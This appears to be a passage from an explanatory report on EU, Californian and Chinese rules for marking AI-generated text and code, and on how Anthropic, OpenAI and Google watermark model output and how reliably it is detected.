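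The European Commission (2025) published the first draft in December with a list of open questions. The Commission asked for "feasible approaches to marking AI-generated software code", which the drafters treated as a type of text. It also asked about very short texts, because marking them would reduce their quality. The drafters evidently did not yet have a method for either that they were ready to require. The draft also proposed a signed certificate of origin for text. It required fingerprinting and logging "where necessary", as the law firm Freshfields notes in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

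The second draft, from March 2026, reduced the certificate to a recommendation. It kept two layers of marking (signed metadata and a watermark) and made fingerprinting and logging optional, as SCL's *European Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice* reports.

The final code of June 2026 keeps the two layers for formats that can hold metadata. The metadata must be digitally signed and, where possible, timestamped. IPTC (2026), a standards body for news media, considers C2PA the only technology that meets these requirements. For free-form text, the code accepts a watermark alone, on the grounds that such text can't carry metadata. That premise is disputable, since C2PA has a method for embedding a manifest in plain text using invisible characters, though it is hardly practical for a short passage.

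Lawyers disagree about whether the code of practice requires a watermark in texts of fewer than 200 tokens. Freshfields reads it as not requiring one. Gleiss Lutz's *New EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* describes a watermark for all content, with looser reliability requirements for very short texts. It adds that providers may restrict the less reliable detection results for such texts to verified experts. That provision would have little purpose if short texts carried no watermark, which favours Gleiss Lutz's reading. Even if the duty covered software code, most of the small Python programs in the benchmarks would count as very short texts under either reading.

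Under the final code, a watermark is sufficient for free-form text, so providers do not have to issue a certificate for it. They must, however, supply signed detection results on request. According to PLMJ, a Portuguese law firm, a signed result includes a hash, an identifier and a timestamp.

A signed detection result is weaker evidence than a certificate issued when the model writes the text, because the result can only confirm what the watermark detector found. If the text had too little entropy to carry a watermark, the provider would sign a negative result for text its own model wrote.

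Providers can't fill this gap with fingerprinting or logging alone, since the final code allows these only as a supplement, as Gleiss Lutz notes.

### Finding the right detector

Each provider's detector recognises only that provider's watermark, so someone with a file of unknown origin may have to try many detectors. Each additional detector raises the chance of a false positive. If ten independent detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human-written texts, about 10% of such texts will get at least one false flag.

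The code offers several ways to avoid this by February 2027. Providers can use a standard interface that routes each query to the right detector, run a shared detector, or put a publicly readable "signpost" in the content to identify which detector to use. A signpost in free-form text would need some room, which a short, predictable output may not have.

### The exclusion of source code

In July 2026 the Commission settled that Article 50(2) does not cover source code. It did so in its guidelines, which are separate from the code of practice. The guidelines define text broadly, as characters or numbers in a sequence that people can read and understand. Programs would fit this definition, but point 68 excludes source code "regardless of whether it is composed of text characters".

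The exclusion covers programming, scripting, markup, query and configuration languages when the content is meant for a computer to interpret, compile or execute. The Commission's examples include SQL, YAML and JSON configuration. The exclusion also covers comments and other explanations in ordinary language that form an integral part of the source code.

The Commission reasons from the purpose of the duty in Article 50(2), which is to protect people from deception and preserve trust in the information they encounter. Under point 67, the duty doesn't target content that is unrelated to this purpose and that people aren't meant to perceive, interpret or act on.

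This reasoning doesn't depend on whether code can carry a watermark. The Commission addresses technical feasibility separately, in points 80 to 83 of the guidelines, where it explains that providers don't have to use a technique that is still undeveloped or not on the market. The December draft is therefore better evidence about feasibility than the July exclusion, but it shows only that the drafters were still looking for a suitable method.

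The exclusion isn't final either. The guidelines are non-binding, the Commission plans to revise them as it gains experience, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can authoritatively interpret the AI Act.

### README files, JSON records and Lean proofs

Many files have both people and programs as readers, and the guidelines don't settle all of these cases.

The exclusion probably doesn't cover a README, the introductory document of a software project, because a README is written for people to read. This holds even though programmers usually write it in Markdown, a simple markup language, and point 68 lists markup languages. A comment inside a program is exempt, but the same paragraph could fall under the duty once a documentation tool copies it to a web page. The provider can't know where a paragraph will end up, which is a practical reason to watermark everything the model writes.

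An internal README might qualify for a different exception. Companies don't have to mark strictly technical output that only a limited group of their own professional staff will use, if they take precautions against misuse and don't intend to share it.

The guidelines mention JSON configuration and schemas but not JSON data records. The invoice record from the first section is probably exempt if a company uses it internally, because point 65 excludes internal analytical systems that extract and structure data without summarising it. Records that only other programs process are also exempt.

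The customer-service record discussed earlier is a less clear case because employees read its `summary` field. The Commission gives AI-generated summaries as an example of content that needs a mark. But it also exempts very short outputs such as single words and captions, and a nine-word summary is close to those.

The definition of text includes sequences of numbers, so an AI-generated table in a published report could need a mark, while a synthetic table used only for training probably would not.

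A Lean proof is written in a programming language for a program to check, so a literal reading of point 68 excludes it. But mathematicians also read Lean files and may want to know whether a model found the argument. An accompanying paper counts as text. If the model writes the paper in LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting, the source file is arguably code, but the finished PDF is a document for people. In a release like OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, the papers would count as text and the Lean files probably as code.

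Coding agents produce several kinds of output in one session. The explanation an agent gives its user is text for a person and can fall under Article 50(2). Its intermediate reasoning and actions such as web requests don't, according to point 63, and neither does the program it writes. The law therefore doesn't require the session logs that could connect these outputs.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act of 2024 covers images, video and audio but not text, so it doesn't apply to code. It requires large providers to put a hidden disclosure in the media their systems create and to offer a free detection tool. For these media, California requires more detail than the EU does. As far as is feasible, the disclosure must convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and a unique identifier. It would help show which model produced a file as well as whether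 AI was involved.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text. Services such as chatbots must add a visible label to the text they generate, for example at the beginning or end. Providers must also put a hidden label containing their name or code and a reference number for the content in the file's metadata. The measures encourage digital watermarks but don't require them.

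The Chinese measures neither mention source code nor exempt it. A visible label could go in a comment, but a plain source file has no standard place for metadata. Users can ask for content without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep logs, including information about the recipient, for at least six months, but the rule doesn't expressly require it to store the content itself.

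### Anthropic

Anthropic watermarks code even though the EU's guidelines exempt code. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (August 2026) describes the watermark, which is a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic applies it worldwide because the company doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region. The watermark is added at the model level, so it is also present in text from Claude Code. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that support it, from Opus 3 to Fable 5.2.

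Anthropic expects less watermarking in code than in most prose. The watermark has no effect where a different term would break the program, but it can still use arbitrary choices, such as those in comments. Anthropic gives no detection rates for code in either document.

Anthropic warns that the watermark may be unreliable for six of the older models if a developer changes the temperature or two other sampling settings, top_p and top_k, which limit the choice to the more likely tokens. Developers often lower the temperature to get repeatable code or data records, so some of the most predictable outputs may also come from settings that weaken the watermark.

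When an agent repeats a person's code to change a few lines, a watermark has an advantage over a search of stored outputs because the copied lines would contain almost no watermark. Anthropic makes the same point about proofreading. But there may be too few new lines to detect the watermark.

A positive result shows only that Claude was probably involved at some point. According to Anthropic, the detector can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited, or identify the user, organisation or chat. The detector is in a private preview for regulators, media, researchers, educational organisations and similar groups, and for some companies that need to check their own output. A programming instructor might therefore get access, but these examples don't include maintainers of open-source projects, who have to judge contributions from strangers.

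Anthropic also attaches C2PA manifests to supported files, such as PNG, JPEG and SVG, and anyone can check the manifests with a free tool. An SVG file is written in a markup language that describes a picture, so at least one format made of code already gets a signed manifest. Anthropic doesn't mention manifests for Python or Lean files.

### OpenAI

OpenAI began later. Its *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (June 2026) described C2PA metadata and watermarks for images but neither for text. OpenAI announced its text watermark on 5 October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, where it calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations". The system is called textGrain, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (2026). OpenAI planned to apply it to eligible output from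 ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, and API customers worldwide can opt in.

It is less clear whether the watermark covers source code. *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code generated* (Bonk, 2026) describes it as covering both text and code. *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* (Southern, 2026) refers to text from ChatGPT and Codex, which could mean only the explanations Codex writes for its users.

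According to OpenAI figures reported in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), the company's text watermark detector catches about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%. After someone changes a quarter of the words, it catches 17%.

These two figures allow a rough estimate of how much signal the edits remove. If the scores of marked and unmarked passages follow bell curves of the same width, a detection rate of 80% means that the average marked passage scores about 3.2 standard deviations above chance, and a rate of 17% means that it scores about 1.4 above. Changing a quarter of the words therefore removes more than half of the signal. This would make sense if the software derives each choice from the few words before it, because changing one word then also disrupts the check on the next few words.

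Code would carry less signal than prose even before any editing. If a program carried a quarter as much signal per token as the prose in OpenAI's test, the same detector would catch only about 6% of unedited 200-token programs. A program would need 16 times as many tokens, or 3,200, to reach a detection rate of 80%.

### Google and other signatories

Google has watermarked text for longer than either company. In May 2024, it announced that it was extending SynthID to text in the Gemini app (Google DeepMind, 2024). *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, July 2026) lists SynthID and C2PA as the company's main tools for transparency.

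Developers have had trouble finding out whether the watermark also applies outside the app. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one participant first said it did not. After checking with "the team", the same person posted a correction saying that text from the Gemini API, Google AI Studio and Antigravity carries the watermark. Antigravity is Google's environment for coding agents, so generated code may well carry it too, but the correction mentions only text and is an informal source.

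Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere have also signed the providers' section of the code of practice. The European Commission counted 103 signatories to that section by 18 November 2026. Signing commits a company to the code's measures, but it doesn't show that the company's models already mark text. If the guidelines' exclusion holds, signing also doesn't commit the company to marking source code. The signatories don't include DeepSeek or Alibaba, two Chinese developers of widely used open-weight models. Article 50(2) applies to providers on the EU market whether or not they sign, but a programmer who runs an open-weight model on a private computer also controls the software that would add the watermark.
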